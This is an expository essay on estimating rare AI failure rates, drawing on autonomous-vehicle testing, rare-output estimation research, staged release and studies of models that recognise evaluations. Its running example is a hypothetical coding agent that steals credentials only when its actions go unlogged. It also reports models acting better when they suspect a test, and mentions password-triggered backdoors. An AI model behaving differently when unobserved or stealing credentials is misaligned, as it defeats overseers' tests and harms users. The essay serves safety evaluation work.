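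Their own measurement is a much easier case. They tested the planning part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes that took 936 hours. The estimated crash rate was 4.16 per 1,000 miles, or one crash every 240 miles, against one every 540,000 miles for an average human driver. Measuring such a high crash rate hardly requires accelerated testing, since about 24,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would be expected to produce 100 crashes. The experiment also gave the planner perfect information about its surroundings, so it leaves out any crashes caused by misreading a camera image.

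Accelerated testing by importance sampling reduces only the error from running a limited number of tests. A bound by He and colleagues puts the true failure rate at no more than the simulated rate plus this error and two others, one from differences between the simulated car and the real one, and one from differences between simulated and real traffic. If human drivers treat a driverless car less politely than the recorded drivers treated each other, the simulated failure rate will be wrong, and simulating a million more miles will make it more precise without correcting it.

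The company can test the coding agent itself, so the simulated system should be close to the real one, provided that the agent behaves the same way in tests. Simulating the agent's surroundings is a bigger problem, because nobody has a calibrated model of everything that users' files contain, although the company could start from its own records of past tasks.

### Rare inputs in very small models

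The failure rate of a language model combines two probabilities. If e(x) is the elicitation probability of input x, the rate is

Σ p(x) · e(x)

The coding agent's failure rate is low because the inputs that trigger the failure are rare, but on those inputs e(x) is 50%. Another agent might have a 5 in 10 million chance of deleting the user's files on every task. Both would cause 50 failures a month. To catch the first agent, a tester has to find one of the rare inputs, while the second can be tested on any task and the difficulty is finding the rare output.

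Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rare inputs in a setting small enough for them to check their estimates. They use three transformers, with one, two and four layers, that always output the highest-scoring token, so the same input always produces the same output. The inputs are strings of random tokens from eight sources, such as hexadecimal digits, Spanish text or Python code. They estimate the probability that the model outputs one particular token.

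To find the true probability of each output token, the researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs from each source. They chose target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs. For the rarest of these tokens, ordinary sampling would need about 15,000 times as many runs to produce one example on average.

Their importance samplers use gradients, which show how changing each input token would move the target's score. One sampler treats each position separately and makes tokens that raise the score more likely. Another takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a high score, so it can also find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The position-by-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton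 think this is because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

They also tried methods that don't need to find a triggering input. The best of these records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated with each other. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method was less accurate than either importance sampler, but more accurate than guessing the same probability for every token.

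Wu and Hilton remain interested in alternatives to importance sampling because it fails when nobody can find an input that causes the event. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that no one can work backwards from a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no input that produces that output, so it would estimate the probability as zero. Yet the probability of any given output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. A language model that misbehaves only after a secret password could defeat a search in the same way, though it's less obvious what calculation would replace the search.

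They add that any method of finding failures can become an importance sampler, as long as the tester can compute the weights. That condition rules out most of the auditing described in the previous section. If one model invents a scenario in which another misbehaves, nobody knows how often real users would create that scenario, so the tester can't compute a weight for the failure.

Two years later, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and inputs. They report that both importance samplers frequently returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because they had found no input that produced them. The earlier scoring had made this hard to see. Its penalty depends on r, the true probability divided by the estimate:

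r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7 and one ten times too high gets 1.4, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. An evaluator estimating an unknown probability has no such curve. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

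Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator based on splitting, which approaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be broken into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before. The tester starts with 1,000 random cases, keeps the 100 that come closest to the event, and makes slightly altered copies until there are 1,000 again. After six rounds, the tester multiplies together the share of cases kept in each round to get the estimate. Parulekar and Liu apply this method to the model's internal activity instead of its text, because a token cannot be changed by a small amount.

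When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and about level with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to avoid false reassurance may prefer that bias, but a method that always overestimates will also make safe systems look dangerous.

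None of these estimates is close to a guarantee. The errors typically vary across target tokens by a factor of between 4 and more than 1,000, depending on the method and the setting. Even the "true" values are uncertain for the rarest events, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of about 48%. Splitting may also find internal states that no actual text could produce. Parulekar and Liu describe their method as a diagnostic and not a certificate. A single token from a four-layer model is also a much simpler event than a theft that takes an agent several commands.

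### Rare outputs from a model steered towards harm

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) extends work on rare outputs to ordinary chat models. It estimates the elicitation probability of a fixed query, here the chance that a model answers it harmfully. The study used 313 plainly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, and five models trained to refuse them. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1, and answers scoring 0.75 or higher counted as harmful.

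They began by asking each question many times. The table shows how many of the requests got at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one answer per request would have rated Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as equally safe. It would also have missed nearly all the requests that these models sometimes answer harmfully.

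Sampling ten thousand answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues sample from an unsafe version of the same model. They find a direction of harmfulness in the model's internal activity, much as Nazeri and colleagues did to guide their search. Adding this direction to the model's activity while it writes makes harmful answers more common. They weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

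Suppose that a model starts its answer to a request with "Sure" only once in 10,000 times, and that 80% of those answers turn out harmful. The altered model starts with "Sure" half the time, after which the original model takes over and finishes the answer. Each answer that starts with "Sure" has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 1,000 answers, the tester would see about 400 harmful ones, which gives an estimated rate of 400 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 8 in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need 12,500 answers on average to produce one harmful answer.

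Switching back to the original model keeps the weights from becoming extreme. The weight of an answer is a product over all its tokens. If the original model gave each token a probability 1% higher than the altered model did, the weight of a 10,000-token answer would be 1.01^10,000, or about 10^43. Such a weight would be mathematically correct, but a few unusual answers would dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore use a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to alter the model, how much to mix it with the original and when to switch back, so that the variation stays low.

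With 1,000 answers per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They report savings of 10 to 20 times across their experiments, and say that 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also tested for flattering the user and making things up in reply to innocent questions. The savings were larger for flattery, which was the rarer of the two.

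These checks can't test estimates below about one in 10,000, because the comparison uses only 10,000 answers. Even a probability of one in 1,000 is uncertain by about a factor of two at that sample size, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful answers. Yet some of their estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. This estimate may be right, or the altered model may have failed to produce the kinds of harmful answer that the original would give. In that case the estimate would be too low because it missed those answers, as the evaluator who tested for payment credentials missed the stolen passwords.

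A slightly different wording of that request raised the estimate for Phi-4 to 1.5 in 1,000, 300 million times higher. Another rewording raised the estimate for Qwen2.5 from exactly zero to 14%. A model wrote the rewordings under instructions to keep the meaning and not to attack the target, so ordinary users could easily write them. An estimate for one query is therefore weak evidence about similar queries, and an estimate of zero is even weaker evidence.

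The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason at length first, though they give a formula for longer conversations. The method also wouldn't help much with the coding agent, because ten ordinary runs are enough when a task has an unlogged credential, and even a model steered towards theft can't steal a credential when the task has none.

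### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

Traffic engineers can learn about crashes from near misses by measuring the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there. If the shortest gaps shrink steadily as the engineers collect more observations, they can extrapolate to a gap of zero, which is a crash. He et al. mention this use of extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest or smallest values in a sample. They warn that its assumptions often fail in practice and that errors in fitting the curve can distort the result.

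Jones and colleagues do something similar with elicitation probabilities, asking how the highest one grows with the number of queries. A query that produces a harmful answer once in 200 attempts is a kind of near miss. An evaluation that runs it once will probably not catch the harmful answer, but the query suggests that a larger set may contain queries more likely to produce harmful answers.

Their method gives each query a score,

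ψ = −ln(−ln e)

where e is the query's elicitation probability. The score rises with e. If the scores have the kind of tail that statisticians call a Gumbel tail, then for high scores the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line. The tester takes the ten highest scores in the evaluation, fits the line, and extends it to rarer queries.

In terms of e, the straight line means that −ln e shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example it halves:

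| Query | −ln e | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 | 10 | 0.005% |
| Worst in 1,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Worst in 10,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Worst in 100,000 | 1.25 | 29% |
| Worst in a million | 0.625 | 54% |

An evaluator who tests 1,000 queries sees only the top two rows. None of them fails even 1% of the time, but the forecast is that about one query in a million will fail more than half the time.

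Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all the evaluation and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

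They compared this with a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. It was less accurate, with an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten worst queries. The difference in accuracy was much larger when they forecast what share of queries would have an elicitation probability above a given level. The line was off by about 0.8 powers of ten and the bell curve by 3 to 4, which shows that typical queries are a poor basis for predicting the worst ones.

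Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, or of a keyword within it, because a model can calculate this in a single pass. But a harmful answer can take many other forms. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and searched them for a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time. Angell and colleagues' method could reduce the computation such measurements require, a use they propose.

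The approach also worked for some misaligned actions, though only as answers to multiple-choice questions. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked a model questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 5 percentage points on average. In the cases that matter for a forecast, where no prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above 50%, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

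They also caution that the forecast uses only ten scores, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the evaluation, and that the evaluation may be too small to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. They add that the queries in use must come from the same distribution as those in the test. The largest extrapolation they checked was a factor of 1,000. They expect the line to continue to billions of queries, which is possible but untested. For the coding agent, going from 10,000 tasks to a month's traffic is a factor of 10,000.

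### A tail that does not rise

This kind of forecast would fail for the coding agent even at a much shorter range. In its version of the table above, the elicitation probability would be zero in every row except the last, where it would jump to 50%. The company's evaluation of 10,000 tasks would almost certainly miss the trigger, so the ten highest elicitation probabilities would all be zero. The score is undefined at zero, and there would be no small nonzero probabilities from which to extrapolate.

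An evaluator might avoid this by measuring something milder, such as how often the agent opens files it doesn't need. This would probably vary from task to task and might produce a perfectly straight line. But the line would predict how often the agent opens unnecessary files, and wouldn't predict the thefts that occur in one task in a million. A good fit shows that the ten worst tasks in the evaluation follow a pattern, but the failures beyond them could still have a different cause.

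Such sharp triggers may be uncommon, however, and the experiments give this some support. Under repeated sampling, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and for many requests the probability of a harmful answer was small but not zero. Jones and colleagues found roughly straight tails for many of their substances. A disposition that came from training, rather than being deliberately planted, would plausibly also appear, more weakly, in circumstances that resemble the trigger condition.

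Suppose the coding agent takes a credential half the time when its use isn't logged, and one time in 1,000 when its use is logged. If one task in 1,000 has a credential within reach, an evaluation of 10,000 tasks would contain about ten such tasks. Running each of them once would give only about a 1% chance of seeing a theft. Running each 1,000 times would produce about ten thefts, and the company would know it had a problem before it had thought of logging. It could then vary the circumstances of those tasks until it found what made theft more likely.

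This is a good reason to measure elicitation probabilities instead of recording a single pass or fail for each task. But most of the evidence for graded behaviour comes from harmful requests, where every query gives the model the same choice between helping and refusing. The multiple-choice questions likewise always include the misaligned action as an option. An agent's misconduct often depends on an opportunity that most tasks don't contain. If a task contains nothing to steal, for example, sampling it repeatedly won't show whether the agent would steal.

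The company can partly address this problem by combining the two methods. It can place a credential in every test task, weight the results by how often credentials occur in use, and look for a rising tail among those tasks alone. If the ten worst tasks share a feature, such as a log that nobody reads, and strengthening that feature makes theft more likely, the company has a reason to trust the extrapolation. If the measured rate of theft stays at zero in every task, the company has some evidence about agents with credentials in logged folders but still has no estimate for unlogged folders.

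## Differences between testing and use, and release in stages

A failure rate measured in testing applies to later use only if the system and the way people use it stay the same. Every statistical method described so far, from the rule of three to importance sampling, depends on this premise. Strigini agrees with the safety engineer Philip Koopman that this premise is normally false for cars, because developers keep changing the software and the places where the cars drive. It can also fail when the developer changes nothing, because some systems behave differently during testing.

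### Volkswagen's test mode

From 2009 to 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the emissions limit in the official laboratory test and exceeded it on the road. In that test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed, published pattern of speeds. The engine software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect the test, and ran the emission controls in full while it lasted. At other times it used a setting under which the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

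Engineers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference a year earlier without looking at the software. They fitted cars with portable measuring equipment and drove one, a Passat, from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. On the road, the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Jetta 15 to 35 times, although both had passed on rollers in a California state laboratory. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving alone couldn't explain the excess. Volkswagen then recalled its cars for a software update that it presented as a repair. California's regulators tested the updated cars, still found too much nitrogen oxide, and kept questioning the company until it admitted what it had done.

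A thousand more passed tests on the rollers would have supported a very tight bound on emissions in the laboratory, but no bound on emissions in traffic. The road measurements worked because the software did not classify them as a test.

Volkswagen's programmers wrote the switch on purpose, but a language model might acquire something similar without anyone intending it, because developers train models partly on artificial tasks that resemble those in evaluations.

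### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one sample from each source, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group reached 92%. Models and people both found agent tasks easier to classify than ordinary chats.

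If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, recognising the test doesn't weaken the evidence. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, examined this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025). They trained models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

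Developers now report signs that a model suspects it is being tested in their system cards, the documents that describe a model's testing at release. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, the model voiced this suspicion in about 13% of transcripts in one automated audit. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Apollo reported that the model voiced it so often in preliminary tests that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. These results cover only what models write down, so unvoiced suspicion could make the problem more common. They also don't show that a model would misbehave if it stopped suspecting a test.

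A small calculation shows what recognition does to the evidence. Suppose that the coding agent's company builds tasks with an unlogged credential in each, and that an assessor begins with θ = 0.5, an even chance that the agent has no disposition to steal. If it has the disposition, it steals in half of these tasks, except that it never steals when it recognises a test. Let w be the probability that an agent with the disposition recognises every test of this kind. After n clean tests, the probability that the agent is harmless is

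θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(w + (1 − w) × 0.5^n))

| Clean tests | w = 0 | w = 0.2 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

If the agent is certain to recognise these tests, they provide no evidence. If there is a one in five chance that it does, ten tests raise the assessor's confidence to 83%, and another 990 do not raise it further.

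Occasional recognition is much less damaging. If the agent recognised each test independently nine times out of ten, it would steal in 5% of the tests instead of 50%, and the company could make up for that by running about 14 times as many. Running more tests doesn't help if the agent recognises the whole set, for instance because every task has the same suspiciously tidy folders. The company then needs tests of another kind, or evidence that the agent can't tell its tests from real tasks. It can get some of that evidence by repeating Needham's measurement on its own tests. A score near 50% would justify a low w.

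### How much of a record survives an update

Most products are updated after their first release, so an assessor also has to decide how far the old version's record counts as evidence about the new one. Discarding the record after every update would waste a great deal of evidence, while carrying it over in full would assume that the update did no harm.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, worked out a case between these two. Their method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, depends on φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Before the new version has run at all, the guaranteed confidence that it meets its target is φ if the old version has an extremely long clean record, and more clean miles by the old version cannot raise it further.

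The developer can then add evidence from clean operation of the new version. The formula for cars in the section on prior evidence gives the amount needed, with φ in place of θ. Suppose the developer aims for a negligible rate of theft and wants 95% confidence that a retrained coding agent steals in fewer than 5 tasks in 10 million. It would need about 1.5 million clean tasks if φ is 0.9 and about 3.1 million if φ is 0.8. If φ is 0.5, it would need 5.9 million, almost as many as the rule of three requires with no earlier record. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, likewise found that the old record helps most while the new version has little operating experience.

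The meaning of φ matters as much as its value. The calculation above requires the assessor's confidence in the new version to be the same however safe the old one turns out to be. An engineer can sometimes argue this from the design. If the only change is an extra monitor that can stop the car, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one failed too. Confidence that newer versions are usually better is weaker. If the assessor has only that, the guaranteed confidence in the new version can fall as the old one's clean record grows, because an exceptionally safe old version is more likely to be one that its successor fails to match.

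Retraining a model is rarely like adding a monitor, because it changes numbers that affect nearly everything the model does. Developers also often retrain a model to make it more capable, which gives no reason to expect it to be safer. A company could defend a high φ after putting a separate program in front of the agent's credentials, but it would have little basis for one after training the agent to finish tasks faster. It could rerun old tests on both versions, but neither result would be likely to show the agent's disposition.

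### New roads and new tools

Even an unchanged system can have a different failure rate in a new place. *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA, gives the example of an automated vehicle tested only in Greenwich and Coventry. Its makers could not get approval for an untried route in Milton Keynes, because roads vary too much for anyone to approve a vehicle for all of them.

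Waymo's record shows how much a city can matter. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 reported crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the miles driven in each from the company's published totals. The last column below, calculated from those figures, shows how many crashes each city would have had at the combined rate of the other three.

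| City | Million miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Predicted from the other three cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 7.0 | 180 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.9 | 345 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.2 | 132 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.2 | 38 |

These rates count crashes of every severity, whoever caused them, so they reflect local traffic more than danger. Even so, they are a poor basis for predicting the rate in another city. Jang also forecast rates for cities outside the study, using their similarity to these four. For Miami, the 95% interval ran from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, which is too wide to be much use. The central estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were all below 1.2, less than half the lowest rate in the table, and look too low. Jang also treats each software release as a point where the risk changes, so even the miles from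 a single city don't all count as evidence about the same system.

A new type of road raises the same problem. Waymo began to carry the public on motorways in November 2025. Motorways have almost no pedestrians or junctions, but a car at 65 miles per hour has nearly five times the kinetic energy of one at 30, so millions of clean miles on city streets are weak evidence about crashes at motorway speed.

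Giving an AI agent a new tool is like letting a self-driving car onto motorways for the first time. If the company lets the coding agent send payments, the agent's record contains no tasks in which it could have done so, and the failure-free bound for such tasks has to start from n = 0.

The company might not even know that use has changed. Suppose, as in the section on coverage, that a credential is within reach in one task in 1,000 and that one task in 1,000 runs without logging. Now suppose the makers of a popular programming tool turn off file logging by default, and all the agent's customers install the update. Every task with a credential within reach now meets the trigger condition. At 100 million tasks a month, the same agent goes from 50 thefts a month to 50,000.

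### Replaying real situations

One remedy is to test a new version on situations recorded in real use. A 2021 Waymo study reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put the company's software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82% and made another 10% less severe. At the human death rate, cars would have to drive more than 6 billion miles to encounter 72 such situations. The study did not cover crashes that only an automated car would cause, because its records came from human drivers.

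Reconstruction also requires estimating what would have happened next. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind would have reacted, but the recording contains only its original movement. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that can make a car brake. A safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. An analyst has to simulate the journey without braking, and the answer depends on the simulation. They also warn that records with too little detail can support dangerously optimistic claims, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively. For example, a log might record that the monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake.

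Replay is simpler for a chatbot. A tester takes a past conversation, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. OpenAI described such a method in December 2025 and reported that models suspected a test much less often than they did in purpose-written evaluations. This is unsurprising, since a real user wrote the question.

The coding agent shows why replay is useful and how it can easily fail. By the figures above, 100,000 tasks a month have a credential within reach, and 100 of those are unlogged. A program can find the 100,000 by searching for text that looks like a credential, even if nobody has realized that logging matters. Replaying all of them once would produce about 50 thefts, and replaying 6,000 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of at least one. Sampling from all tasks would take 6 million replays for the same chance. But a test environment usually records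 every file access, and if the agent can see this, the unlogged tasks become logged ones and the agent behaves well. The company has to restore the original settings along with the files, and watch for theft without changing them.

The new agent also tends to depart from the log during long tasks. If it chooses the same command as the old agent 95% of the time, it has only an 8% chance of still following the log after 50 commands. From the first difference on, the company has to simulate the replies to the agent's commands, as with the car. Past tasks reflect what customers asked of the old agent, and customers will ask more of a better one.

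### Confidence from gradually enlarged operation

Kalra and Paddock expected that some uncertainty about automated cars would remain no matter what developers did before release. As an intermediate step, they suggested pilot studies in which developers, insurers, the government and consumers would share liability. They also wanted planned adaptive regulation, meaning rules that require new evidence to be collected and that regulators revise as it comes in. For example, a regulator might allow 50 cars in one district and set a date for a safety board to decide whether to allow 500.

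How large the next step may be is a question that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, answer mathematically. They build on the argument from probable perfection, where θ is the prior probability that the system has no relevant fault. Suppose that it has run for some time without a mishap, and that the developer wants to run it for k times as long again. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first period. It would survive both periods with probability x^(k+1), so the chance of a clean second period, given a clean first one, is

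(θ + (1 − θ) x^(k+1)) / (θ + (1 − θ) x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the worst answer. A very unreliable system would have failed already, and an almost perfect one will probably survive the next period too, so the worst case lies between them. For θ = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst case is a system that had about a 69% chance of getting this far, and the formula gives a 95% chance of surviving the next period. An assessor who starts with 92% confidence can therefore use a clean record to justify five times as much operation again, at a 5% risk of a mishap. Bishop and colleagues call this permitted amount of further operation the confidence horizon.

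The horizon depends strongly on θ. At the same 5% risk, a θ of 82% supports a further period only as long as the record, and a θ of 50% supports one a fifth as long. To support a period a hundred times as long as the record, θ has to be about 95% before the record is taken into account, and the record then adds almost nothing.

The horizon is shorter when a fleet is growing. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap. With k = 5 and no further vehicles, the horizon is ten years. If a factory then adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon falls to about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year would keep it above 15 months. When a fleet grows at a constant rate from nothing, its total operation grows with the square of time, so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed. After one year with k = 5, that is 1.45 years. Software use can grow faster still.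 If it doubles every month, so does total operation, and with k = 5 the horizon stays at about 2.6 months however long the clean record becomes.

For this to work, Bishop and colleagues require that the system and its use stay the same, that the early operation be a fair sample of what follows, and that there be no mishaps, since a single one destroys the confidence the method has built up. They think these conditions are plausible for a heavy truck in a mine. For cars sold to the public, they recommend the method only for the early period, because developers change the software often and a large enough fleet will have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. For such cars, θ is again the probability that the failure rate is negligible.

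### The coding agent, released in stages

Suppose the company trusts its development process enough to set θ at 0.92, which is too optimistic, and starts from its evaluation of 10,000 tasks without a theft. At each stage, it allows five times as many tasks as the agent has completed so far without a theft. The last column gives the chance that the real agent steals during a stage, given that it has not stolen before then.

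| Stage | Tasks allowed | Clean total afterwards | Chance of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 300,000 | 360,000 | 14% |
| 3 | 1.8 million | 2.2 million | 59% |
| 4 | 10.8 million | 13 million | 99.5% |

The assessor accepts a 5% risk at each stage. These risks all come from the same 8% chance that the fault exists, so they don't add up to 20%. In this case the fault does exist, and the agent has only about a 1 in 650 chance of getting through stage 4.

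Staging reduces the number of thefts that happen between the first one and its discovery, but it doesn't make the first theft any less likely per task. The first theft comes after 2 million tasks on average, whether the company handles them in 14 hours or in two months. If a customer takes a week to notice it, an agent at full traffic would steal about 12 more credentials in that week. An agent in stage 3, with the 1.8 million tasks spread over a month, would probably steal none.

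All of this depends on somebody noticing the thefts, which the access logs won't show. The choice of early users also matters, because enthusiasts who volunteer for a trial may never send the kind of task that a payments firm does. Their tasks are therefore not a fair sample, even if the agent's record on them is clean. Giving the new agent a random 1% of all tasks would solve that problem, but it would then take six months to complete 6 million tasks.

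For AI models, the first stage is often use by the developer's own staff, and a developer can withdraw a model at that stage too. In July 2026 OpenAI described pausing and later resuming internal use of a long-horizon model, one meant to work on a task for a long time without supervision. A pause stops exposure from growing while the developer investigates. When use resumes, the value of the earlier record depends on what has changed. If the developer has only added a monitor, it may have a good case for a high φ, but if it has retrained the model, the earlier record counts for little.

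The effects of an update can also persist after a pause. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that stored memories, learned skills and external files can preserve an update's influence after developers have removed the update. A company that returns to last month's coding agent would also have to check the notes that the newer agent saved for later tasks. The survey calls for independent assessment after a revision, and for stronger outside evidence when a change is harder to reverse.

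### Copies that fail together

In the 2022 talk *Test-centric safety assurance*, Koopman lists growth by miles, phased deployment and "probably perfect" arguments among the schemes that won't work as people expect. Koopman also calls safety testing without a driver unsafe in itself. Strigini mentions the opposite view, from another RAND report, that adopting imperfect cars early would make roads much safer sooner. He adds that this raises an ethical question about moving risk between present and future users.

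Identical copies make the problem worse. Human drivers differ, so one person's blind spot seldom affects many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and so many Waymo cars stopped in the streets that the company suspended its service. A fleet can drive millions of clean miles before anything like this happens, but those miles are poor evidence of how the cars will handle it, because no copy has yet met the condition. The change in default logging described above would likewise affect every copy of the coding agent at once. A larger pilot would not have revealed the problem earlier, because no customer's settings had changed yet.

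A small release limits the damage even from a failure that all copies share. If 1% of tasks go to the new agent when the logging default changes, it commits 500 thefts a month instead of 50,000. This holds for any harm that grows with the number of tasks, even if the company didn't foresee the cause.

Release in stages gives much weaker protection against a harm that one run can cause. Restricting a model to a hundred users does little good if one answer gives one of them the missing step for a biological weapon, because the developer can't recall the answer after learning of it. Internal use has a similar weakness, because a developer's staff are few but may give the model access to the company's most sensitive systems. For harms like these, the developer needs confidence before the first stage, based on the kinds of evidence that support a high θ.

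A developer can also limit the harm from a single failure. During the early stages, the coding agent's company could ask customers to use only payment keys with a low spending limit, so that a theft would lose little money. But the clean record from those stages would then include no tasks with keys worth stealing, which the agent would first encounter in the later stages.
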